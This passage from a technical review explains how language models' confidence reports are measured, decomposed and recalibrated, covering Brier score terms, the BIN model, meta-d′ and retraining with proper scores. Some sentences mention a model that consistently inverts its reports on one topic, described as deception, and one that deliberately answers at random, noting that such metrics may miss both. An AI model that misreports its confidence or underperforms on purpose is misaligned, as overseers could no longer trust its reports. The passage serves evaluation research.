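Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for regions where a model is consistently too confident or not confident enough. For each case, they subtract the report from the outcome, and they train a small network to place cases with similar errors near each other. Averaging the errors of neighbouring cases then reduces the noise in single outcomes. If the network isolated every case, chance would look like a pattern, so the training penalizes neighbourhoods that are too small.

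One study tested 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 model-dataset combinations. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41 percent of the test cases on average. In several model families, the differences between regions increased with model size.

The two methods can disagree about the same region. The model in the earlier example reports accurately on chemistry but inverts its reports on history. Its errors of +0.8 and −0.8 cancel over all history statements, so the average error is 0 and history looks well calibrated. Among statements with a report of 0.9, however, 90 percent of those about chemistry are true, compared with only 10 percent of those about history. Comparing topics at equal reports therefore finds the full 0.16. Averaging errors would reveal the inversion only if the network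 also separated likely history statements from unlikely ones.

Dey and colleagues developed a statistical test for errors that remain after recalibration. The researcher must choose in advance how to measure similarity between cases, and this choice determines which of these errors the test can find. The test counts each prompt as one independent unit, even if the model answered it several times, because answers to the same prompt often share a mistake.

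### Comparing one model with another

UNC depends on the outcomes. If the outcome is whether a given statement is true, every model tested on the same statements has the same UNC. Igoe and colleagues balanced their hypotheses so that half were true, so UNC was 0.25 for every model. If the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, UNC is a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, so it can differ between models that answer the same questions.

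This can make raw DSC values misleading. DSC cannot exceed UNC, which is 0.25 for a model that answers half of its questions correctly and 0.0475 for one that answers 95 percent correctly. If the second model identified every one of its mistakes, its DSC would be 0.0475, which is lower than the 0.05 the first model would get by reaching a fifth of its maximum. Dividing DSC by UNC gives 100 percent for the second model and 20 percent for the first.

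Giving both models the same fixed answers to judge is better, because the outcomes are then identical. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that UNC cancels on shared outcomes, so the difference between two Brier scores is the difference in DSC plus the difference in MCB. This also holds for several signals from one model. In Ghosh and colleagues' matched data, agreement among sampled answers beat verbalized confidence by 0.032 on DSC but was 0.006 worse on MCB. The net gain of 0.026 differs from the actual Brier score difference of 0.025 because of the residual from binning.

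Matching also requires a rule for missing reports. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two models only on questions where both gave a usable prediction. It rejects filling the gaps with 0, 0.5 or the model's average, because failures to give a readable number are not random and each substitute would bias the comparison differently. However, dropping those questions means the result applies only to questions that both models answered.

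UNC also differs between datasets that contain different proportions of 1s, so *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* compares the terms only within each dataset. Dividing by UNC does not fully fix this, because when a dataset mixes very easy and very hard questions, a model can get a high share just by telling the two apart. Comparisons should also use the same estimator and number of cases, because a model that cannot tell 1s from 0s can appear better at it when tested on 100 cases than on 10,000.

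## Random error in reports

A model can also lose discrimination (DSC) by accident. Its hidden state may separate likely statements from unlikely ones, but sampling sometimes puts the wrong number in its report. The resulting reports and outcomes look like those of a less informed, overconfident model.

### Swapping reports at random

An earlier example had an informed model that gives the accurate report (0.9 or 0.1) three quarters of the time and swaps the two numbers otherwise, which makes its recalibrated reports 0.7 and 0.3. The DSC falls from 0.16 to 0.04, because both frequencies are now only 0.2 away from the base rate of 0.5. The miscalibration (MCB) rises from 0 to 0.04, because both reports are 0.2 too extreme. If s is the chance of a swap, the general formulas are

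MCB = 0.64s²
DSC = 0.16(1 − 2s)²
Brier score = 0.09 + 0.64s.

The score worsens in proportion to the number of swaps, but the loss is not divided evenly between the two terms. With a swap rate of one in ten, the score is 0.064 worse, and lower DSC accounts for 0.058 of that. The figures are the same for the model that inverts every report on a topic covering a tenth of the statements, so the decomposition can't be used to distinguish occasional accidents from consistent deception on a small topic.

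A model with no random error could also produce the numbers for a swap rate of one quarter. It could sort statements only into a group that is 70 percent true and a group that is 30 percent true, and it would report these chances as 0.9 and 0.1. Random error therefore looks like partial ignorance combined with overconfidence.

### Asking more than once

An overseer can try to tell these two models apart by repeating the question. The overconfident model gives the same report each time. If the noisy model makes a new random swap each time, its replies vary, and their average contains more information than any single reply.

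| Times asked | MCB of the average | DSC of the average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.108 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.156 | 0.136 |
| Without limit | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.130 |

Averaging 20 replies brings the DSC almost back to 0.16. The MCB falls at first and then returns to about 0.04, but for a different reason. A single reply is too extreme, but because a quarter of the replies are swapped, the average of many settles near 0.7 for likely statements and 0.3 for unlikely ones, which is too cautious.

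Repeating the question does not help if the model makes the same error each time. Suppose some feature of the wording makes the model swap its report for a quarter of the statements every time it sees them. All 20 replies to a statement then agree, and the DSC stays at 0.04. Both kinds of error can also occur together. If a swap that persists across replies and a swap that varies between replies each have a probability of about 0.15, a single reply again has a DSC of 0.04, but even unlimited repetition raises it only to 0.08.

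Agreement between replies is weak evidence of accuracy because the replies could all share the same mistake. Claude's repeated confidence ratings for the same MMLU-Pro question had an average standard deviation of only 0.021, which suggests that they contain little random error but not that they are accurate.

### Overconfidence without biased judgement

Psychologists had the same difficulty with human confidence. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, reports that when people state 90 percent confidence on questions with two possible answers, they are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time. The model that swaps a quarter of its reports would be at the lower end of that range, although its underlying probabilities are accurate.

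Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used random error to reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings. Studies that compared people's reports with objective probabilities generally found underconfidence, while studies that grouped answers by stated confidence found overconfidence. The swapped reports show both patterns at once. Likely statements are true with probability 0.9 but receive an average report of only 0.7, which looks like underconfidence. Yet only 70 percent of the statements that receive a report of 0.9 are true, which looks like overconfidence.

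*From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* models a report as a continuous inner degree of confidence with random error added. The model adds the error to the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every report between 0 and 1. For example, if the inner confidence is 0.9, an error of +1 gives a report of 0.96 and an error of −1 gives 0.77, so the two reports average 0.86. Errors pull the average report towards the middle, but they also push some moderate judgements outwards, so any group of extreme reports includes some that came from moderate judgements.

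Random error can produce overconfidence, but it does not necessarily account for all of it. Budescu and colleagues (1997) developed a method for separating the overconfidence due to error from the rest. It compares the observed overconfidence with the amount that perfectly calibrated judgements plus random error would produce. In the running example, error alone explains why reports of 0.9 come true 70 percent of the time. If another model with the same rate of swaps were right only 60 percent of the time when it reported 0.9, error would not explain the additional ten-point gap. In a new study, Budescu and colleagues found clear overconfidence beyond what error predicted.

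Systematic mistakes can also produce overconfidence without any random error. McKenzie simulated people who judge two competing answers. The confidence that each answer would deserve on its own varied between 0.01 and 0.99, and the correct confidence in the first answer was its value divided by the sum of the two. If both answers deserved 0.8, the correct confidence was 0.5. Simulated people who ignored the alternative had an average confidence of 0.747 but an expected accuracy of 0.630. Those who took full account of it had 0.690 for both.

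The interpretation remained controversial. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attributed overconfidence to random error seemed to use the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (*Psychological Review*, 2000) criticized Erev, Wallsten and Budescu's paper. Part of the difficulty is that "overconfidence" can refer to a person's judgement or to their reports. Someone who acts on a report of 0.9 when the chance is 0.7 suffers the same loss whether bias or random error caused the gap.

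### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model, a statistical model that treats noise as a separate component. In their introductory example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss reports 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The variance of these reports equals their covariance with the outcome (both are 0.0625) because all the variation comes from relevant information.

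Another forecaster sees two tosses, does not realize that one is unrelated to the outcome, and reports 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The variance rises to 0.1875 while the covariance stays at 0.0625, so Satopää and colleagues count 0.0625 as information and the other 0.125 as noise. In Murphy's split, however, the DSC falls from 0.0625 to 0.021 and the MCB rises from 0 to 0.083, as if the forecaster had lost two thirds of their information.

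For real events, the BIN model assumes a normally distributed variable Z* with variance 1, which represents the sum of all the signals that bear on an event. The event happens if Z* is positive. A second normal variable, Z, represents the forecaster's interpretation of the signals they have seen. Three parameters describe how Z relates to Z*:

bias μ = E[Z] − E[Z*]
information γ = Cov(Z, Z*)
noise δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

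Bias means that the forecaster gives probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Information runs from 0, for a forecaster who has no relevant signals, to 1, for one who has all of them. Noise is any variation in Z that is unrelated to the event. The forecaster's report is

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. The BIN model depends on this assumption because it can separate noise from missing information only if uncorrected noise makes reports too extreme. A forecaster who knew about the noise would make more moderate reports to allow for it. Satopää and colleagues show that these corrected reports would have the same distribution as those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information of γ²/(γ + δ). For example, a forecaster with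 information of 0.5 and noise of 0.5 would look exactly like one with information of 0.25 and no noise.

Other causes of extreme reports can therefore appear as noise. Suppose half of the events happen, and a forecaster with information of 0.5 and no noise doubles every report's value on the normal scale, so that 0.8 becomes 0.95. The BIN model's equations fit these reports exactly with information of 0.73 and noise of 0.34, although the exaggeration is not random. Satopää and colleagues say that they treat overconfidence as noise, not bias, and that the noise term may absorb systematic effects missing from their model.

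The BIN model also assumes that forecasters within a group are interchangeable and that events are independent and share the same parameters. Its estimates remained reasonably accurate in simulations that violated the normality or independence assumption.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project's thousands of volunteers took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned people to probability training and to teams. It also grouped the top 2 percent of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. The estimates below are for forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The sets of questions differ, so the same group can have different values in different rows.

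| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.36 → −0.09 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.19 → 0.08 |

Lower noise contributed most to accuracy in all three comparisons. Compared with untrained individuals' Brier score, superforecasters' score was 23.5 percent lower because of less noise, 15.0 percent lower because of less bias and 8.1 percent lower because of more information. The effects interact, so the researchers averaged them over every order in which the three parameters could change. Probability training was meant to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates, but nearly all of its benefit came from lower noise.

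The tournament results also give a reason to doubt the assumption about awareness. In the last ten days before a question was settled, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, with average forecasts below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them deliberately exaggerated to finish first. Changing a forecast from 0.05 to 0.005 slightly improves the score when the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always. Because the Brier score is proper, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of finishing first.

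### Comparing confidence with answers

A model that answers a question and then states its confidence bases both on much the same evidence. If its answers are good but its confidence barely separates the right ones from the wrong ones, some information was probably lost in producing the confidence report. Psychologists measure this loss with meta-d′, a statistic from signal detection theory.

The theory applies to tests with two kinds of items, such as true and false statements. It assumes that each item produces evidence at some point on a scale, and that the evidence follows a normal distribution for each kind, with the same variance for both. The person or model gives one answer above a cut-off and the other answer below it. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

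d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z is the inverse of Φ, H is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F is the share of false statements that it calls true. If these shares are 90 and 10 percent, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56.

Evidence far from the cut-off makes an answer more likely to be right, so an ideal observer would base its confidence on that distance. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means some of that evidence was lost. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a value above 1 indicates the confidence draws on information beyond what determined the answers.

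*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used this ratio to test three language models on two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from a sentence. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task had 20,000 trials, and the other two had 10,000 each.

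| M-ratio | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios were significantly below 1, so the confidence ratings were less informative than the answers would allow. AUROC would have been misleading because it tends to be higher when the task is easier for the model. GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the tasks, but its M-ratio did not differ significantly between them. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

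The M-ratio partly solves the problem with low DSC because the answers serve as a second report. But it cannot detect information that a model leaves out of both its answers and its confidence. A model that deliberately answers at random has a d′ of 0, so the ratio is undefined. A low ratio also doesn't show whether the loss is random or systematic.

Open-ended questions raise a further problem because their items don't fall into two fixed types. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) originally calculated M-ratios for four open models on factual questions of this kind by using correct and incorrect answers as the two types. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forced the ratio close to 1, so Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios in a later version.

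Cacioli replaced it with the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. For confidence sorted into bins, this ratio equals DSC divided by uncertainty (UNC) under the log score. The informed model from the running example gets 0.53, and swapping a quarter of its reports lowers the ratio to 0.12. Cacioli found values from 0.151 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.300 for Llama-3-8B-Base on the TriviaQA questions, using token probabilities as the confidence signal.

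The values predicted how useful the confidence was for choosing which answers to keep. Keeping only the more confident half raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points, from 47.8 to 74.0 percent, and Gemma's by 17 points, from 62.7 to 80.1 percent.

Errors in the outcomes can also distort these measurements. The automatic grader in Cacioli's earlier versions missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, often because the correct answer was inside a longer sentence. With better grading, Mistral-7B-Instruct's value fell from 0.328 to 0.206, which moved it from first place to third. A perfect inverse relation between accuracy and informative confidence also disappeared on a second set of questions. In the running example, randomly mislabelling a quarter of the outcomes has exactly the same effect on MCB and DSC as swapping a quarter of the reports. Asking the model again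 would not help, because the labels would still be wrong.

### Changing the scale and the format

Some of the error in verbalized confidence comes from the way researchers ask for it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six main models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the three most common numbers made up 78 to 92 percent of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68 percent of the questions, and 79 percent of those answers were right.

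They then asked for confidence on other scales. When they varied only how fine the scale was, with ranges from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, the 0-to-20 scale gave the best results on average. Compared with the usual 0-to-100 scale, it raised GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Every model had its lowest meta-d′ on the 0-to-5 scale, probably because that scale merged too many different degrees of confidence.

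Dai and Wang also calculated d′ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection applies to their M-ratios, which do not measure what share of the information behind the answers reached the confidence reports. But GPT-5.2's meta-d′ itself rose from 1.84 to 1.92 with the shorter scale, and the models' accuracy stayed about the same across scales, so the improvement was in the reports rather than the answers.

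Ghosh and colleagues made larger changes to the format. They used three formats for the same questions: the number and the answer-or-pass choice described earlier, and five labels from "certain" to "no idea". Before the test, they decided to treat the formats as measures of the same confidence only if every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
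| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass choice | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass choice | 0.247 |

These values are low partly because most of the numbers were 90 or higher. When replies are so close together, even small errors can change their order. A choice between answering and passing has only two values, which also limits how closely it can match a finer scale.

Random error alone doesn't easily explain the negative correlation. If every format reflected the same underlying confidence with its own independent error, the errors would weaken the correlations but not reverse them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the negative value ran from −0.111 to −0.030, so sampling chance is an unlikely explanation. The formats may have prompted different habits, such as passing on questions that looked hard while still writing a high number for confidence. Differences between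 the five models and six question sets tested could also have contributed.

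## Correcting the report by recalibration and by retraining

One way to find out what is wrong with a model's reports is to try to repair them. If a researcher changes only the reported numbers and the score becomes good, the reports must already have separated likely statements from unlikely ones. If changing the numbers doesn't help but further training does, the information may already have been in the model's hidden state. Both tests can mislead, because a recalibrated report can look excellent while containing no information, and training can teach a model something new.

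### Three standard corrections

Recalibration replaces each report r with g(r). The researcher fits the function g on cases with known outcomes, then applies it to new cases. Two common methods use the log-odds of the report, logit(r) = ln(r/(1 − r)), which is 0 for a report of 0.5, positive for higher reports and negative for lower ones.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

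g(r) = σ(logit(r)/T).

A T above 1 pulls every report towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes reports towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a constant b, which can shift all the reports up or down:

g(r) = σ(a · logit(r) + b).

Isotonic regression, which CORP also uses, doesn't assume a formula for g. Among all functions that never fall as the report rises, it chooses the one that minimizes

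Σ (g(r) − y)²

over the fitting cases.

The table compares the methods on the informed model that reports 0.9 for likely statements and 0.67 for unlikely ones, assuming enough data to fit each method as well as possible.

| Correction | Corrected reports | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.67 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.4 | 0.71 and 0.57 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
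| Platt scaling, a = 2.95, b = −4.29 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 |

Temperature scaling fails because it can't move either report below 0.5. Both start above 0.5, so their logits are positive, and dividing a positive logit by T leaves it positive. More generally, Shen (2026) shows in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the gap between the average report and the accuracy. If every report is above 0.5 and the accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE therefore exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy, whatever the value of T.

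Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice question sets, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was at the upper end of the range searched, and the ECE stayed within about one percentage point of the limit. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, answered 22.4 percent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its limit was 0.276. Its ECE was 0.631 before recalibration, 0.283 with temperature scaling, and 0.060 with Platt scaling.

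Platt scaling can also repair a fully inverted model, because a slope of −1 turns 0.1 into 0.9 and 0.9 into 0.1. A negative fitted slope would therefore suggest inversion, but all 22 of Shen's fitted slopes were positive.

### Why recalibration cannot add discrimination

Recalibration gives all cases with the same report r the same corrected report g(r), so it can keep the original groups or merge some of them, but it cannot split a group. Discrimination (DSC) therefore stays the same or falls, as it does under one-to-one and many-to-one distortions.

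Recalibration can remove only miscalibration (MCB), so the grouping loss remains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a correction g that differs from the recalibrated report c adds an average of d(g(r), c) to the score, so the best score recalibration can achieve is UNC − DSC.

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so a strictly increasing correction leaves it unchanged, but isotonic regression can change it by creating ties. Suppose a model gives different reports to two equally large groups, and the outcome frequency is 0.6 in the group with the lower report and 0.4 in the other. The model's AUROC is 0.40 and its DSC is 0.01. Isotonic regression merges the groups, which raises AUROC to 0.50 and lowers DSC to 0. A small rise in AUROC after isotonic regression is therefore not evidence that the correction added information.

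The proof applies only if the correction uses nothing but the report. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often use temperature scaling, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used this method with four options and states that it leaves AUROC unchanged. That is true for two options, but with more than two, AUROC can change because the corrected confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.

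Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 0.6 on one question and divides the other 0.4 equally among three options. On another question, it gives its favoured answer 0.55 and a single rival 0.45. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the 0.6 to 0.41 and the 0.55 to 0.53, so the second answer now has the higher probability. Temperature scaling can therefore change discrimination, because its result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, which the favoured answer's probability alone doesn't show.

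### When a low calibration error means an empty report

Recalibration can turn any uninformative set of reports into a constant report of the base rate, which has an ECE of 0. A low ECE after correction therefore shows only that the correction worked. A researcher can test whether the reports contained information about the outcomes by comparing the corrected Brier score with that of the constant report, as CORP does to calculate DSC.

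In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, for example, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, 2,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The model answered 57.6 percent correctly, so reporting a confidence of 0.576 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.244.

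| Report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.510 |
| Verbalized, temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.504 |
| Verbalized, Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.244 | 0.481 |
| Normalized P(True), temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.218 | 0.692 |

The fitted temperature was 17.6, which compressed every report into the range from 0.44 to 0.56. Platt scaling moved the reports to between 0.56 and 0.61, close to the model's accuracy, and gave the lowest ECE in the table. But its Brier score was no better than the constant report's, so the verbalized confidence contained almost no usable information about which answers were right.

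The last row shows that the model had information about its own correctness that its verbalized confidence did not reflect. Hedna and colleagues computed this row's signal by asking the model whether its answer was true, asking the same about alternative answers, and comparing the resulting probabilities. After temperature scaling, the signal scored 0.026 better than the constant report. Recalibrating the verbalized confidence could not have revealed this information.

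AUROC fell slightly after temperature scaling. Applying one strictly increasing correction to every report cannot change AUROC, but Hedna and colleagues used cross-validation, which fits a separate temperature for each fifth of the data. The pooled reports therefore did not all go through the same function. This is a more likely cause of the drop than their own explanation, that such losses are inherent to recalibrating overconfident models.

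Shen's results show the same problem in other models. After Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an ECE of only 0.022 on the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.522, close to chance. Isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into a single level. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions, or about ten per level, so many of the merged levels may have differed only by chance. Others may have had real differences that 200 questions were too few to detect.

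Shen also tested whether the corrected confidence could decide which answers to accept and which questions to pass to a human. This required a confidence threshold above which, with 95 percent certainty, at most 20 percent of the answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations had such a threshold. In two of these, the models were already right on 88 and 92 percent of the science questions and the threshold accepted more than 93 percent of their answers, so the confidence reports contributed little to meeting the error limit.

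Recalibration can also show that a report was informative. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013 and its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.128. The model answered 72.9 percent of the questions correctly, so a constant report of 72.9 percent would have scored about 0.198. The original reports were better than that by only about 0.014 and the recalibrated ones by about 0.07, so miscalibration had offset most of the value of the information in the original reports.

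The same correction worked much less well on three other sets of factual questions, where the model answered only 26 percent correctly on average. The average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.274, and the corrected Brier score was 0.236. Always reporting the model's accuracy on each set would have given an average Brier score below 0.18. Shen's best temperatures also depended on the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A fitted correction therefore describes how a model reports on a particular kind of question and may be wrong for others.

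### Separate corrections for subgroups

One way around the limit on recalibration is to let the correction depend on the type of case as well as the report. This was new for language models in 2024. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) used a knowledge base to generate about 10,000 questions each on birth years, company founders and composers. They measured the confidence of the open model Mistral-7B by how much its sampled answers agreed with each other. For birth years, this confidence was close to the model's actual accuracy for American and French people, but far from it for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

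Their method uses a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's top-layer hidden states, then fits a separate isotonic regression in each group. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B on the composer questions, again with confidence based on agreement. The scores add the penalties for both outcomes, so they are twice the usual size.

| Correction | Brier score | MCB | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
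|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| One isotonic regression | 0.339 | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| One per group | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

A single isotonic regression removed nearly all the miscalibration, but the estimated grouping loss almost doubled. Merging reports can increase the grouping loss, but the Brier score minus MCB rose only from 0.331 to 0.338, so the true grouping loss can hardly have risen by more than 0.007. Most of the apparent increase probably comes from the estimate, a lower bound that may have moved closer to the true value. With separate corrections, the Brier score minus MCB fell to 0.266, which is a real gain in information.

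It is less clear whether this information counts as the model's knowledge. Suppose a model reports 0.5 for every statement, and 80 percent of the chemistry statements are true but only 20 percent of the history statements. Correcting by topic gives reports of 0.8 and 0.2, with a DSC of 0.09. All of that discrimination comes from the person who recorded the topics and counted the outcomes.

Chen and colleagues formed their groups from hidden states, so the information that separates the groups was inside the model. But the hidden state for a question about a composer also contains some information about the composer's name. The tree could learn from the labelled answers that the model is often wrong about certain kinds of names, even if the model itself contained no link between those names and its errors.

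As with probes, a researcher can check this against a baseline that uses only the text of the questions. Running the correction with the groups but without the reports also helps show how much the reports add. Chen and colleagues found no advantage for their method on open-ended questions, so the groups may have mostly captured differences between people, companies and songs.

### What a rise in discrimination shows

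Retraining changes how a model gets from its input to its report, so it can raise DSC. If DSC rises on new questions even though the training taught no facts about them, the natural conclusion is that the model already had the information and has learned to report it.

A rival explanation is that the training taught the model new cues. A model trained on thousands of its own graded answers could learn that it usually gets questions about minor composers wrong. It could then report low confidence on new ones, even though it had no information about its unreliability on them before training. DSC would rise on new questions here too.

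Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave nearly every answer the highest confidence and had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions. Cacioli asked the model each of 2,000 questions ten times and trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC rose to 0.774.

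The first comparison was a model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled confidence values. Its AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the answer format cannot explain the rise. But shuffling also removes any connection between kinds of questions and errors, so this comparison does not rule out that training on the unshuffled values taught the model new cues.

In the second comparison, which bears more directly on that possibility, probes of the model before training predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.837, higher than the retrained model's reports achieved. The hidden states therefore contained enough information before training to account for the rise. Since the probes also learned from labelled answers, they may have used the same cues about types of questions. The experiment supports the claim that the information was encoded before training, but not that the model already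 treated it as a sign of uncertainty.

Cacioli calls this result exploratory because it departed from the preregistered plan. That plan used only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. From that result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model had nothing more to report.

Retraining also changed the answers. Accuracy on the new questions fell from 57.2 to 49.7 percent, so the AUROC values before and after retraining come from different sets of answers. Almost all the new reports were either 5 percent or 95 percent. Answers reported at 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those reported at 95 percent were right 77.1 percent of the time. These figures give a DSC of about 0.075 and an MCB of about 0.031. The model had learned to separate its answers into a less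 accurate and a more accurate group, but its reports overstated the difference between them.

### Proper scores as training rewards

Researchers can reward the model with a proper score once the outcome is known, instead of giving it target probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Each question came with summaries of articles published before the forecast date. The outcome was whether the event happened, so UNC was the same for every version of the model.

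The model produced eight forecasts for each training question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Many versions of this procedure also divide the rewards by their spread within each group of eight, but Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it would distort the incentives of the proper score.

They compared five rewards: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low decision thresholds, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 0.5. All five rewards have the same ideal report, but they penalize departures from it differently, so limited training can lead to different models.

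The last three columns of the table come from the bias, information and noise (BIN) model. They show how much each component contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative value means the component made the score worse.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
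| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

Lower bias contributed most to the improvement under every reward, although under Beta(8,8) information contributed nearly as much. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Simple recalibration could have achieved some of this improvement.

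The rise in AUROC was smaller, and some of it probably came from lower random error. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts from the untrained model, its AUROC rose to 0.742, about the same as for single forecasts from the model trained with the log score. But the median also helped the trained models, and the one trained with the Brier score reached 0.771, so lower random error does not explain the whole rise.

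The rest could be information the model already had or cues it learned in training. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the model could have learned, for example, that announced agreements rarely get signed by the deadline. A test on a different kind of forecasting question would help distinguish these explanations.

Differences between the rewards are also hard to interpret. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the log and Brier scores three times each, and the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both. The BIN estimates still showed more information in the models trained with the Brier score, and less bias and noise in those trained with the log score. Turtel and colleagues regard this contrast as robust.

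However, the BIN model can misclassify exaggeration as a mixture of information and noise, as the exaggerating forecaster showed earlier. If the models trained with the Brier score only gave more extreme forecasts, we would see the same pattern, and AUROC would not change. Their higher average ECE (0.066 against 0.043) is consistent with this. The contrast therefore does not show that training with the Brier score led the models to learn more or to reveal more of what they knew.

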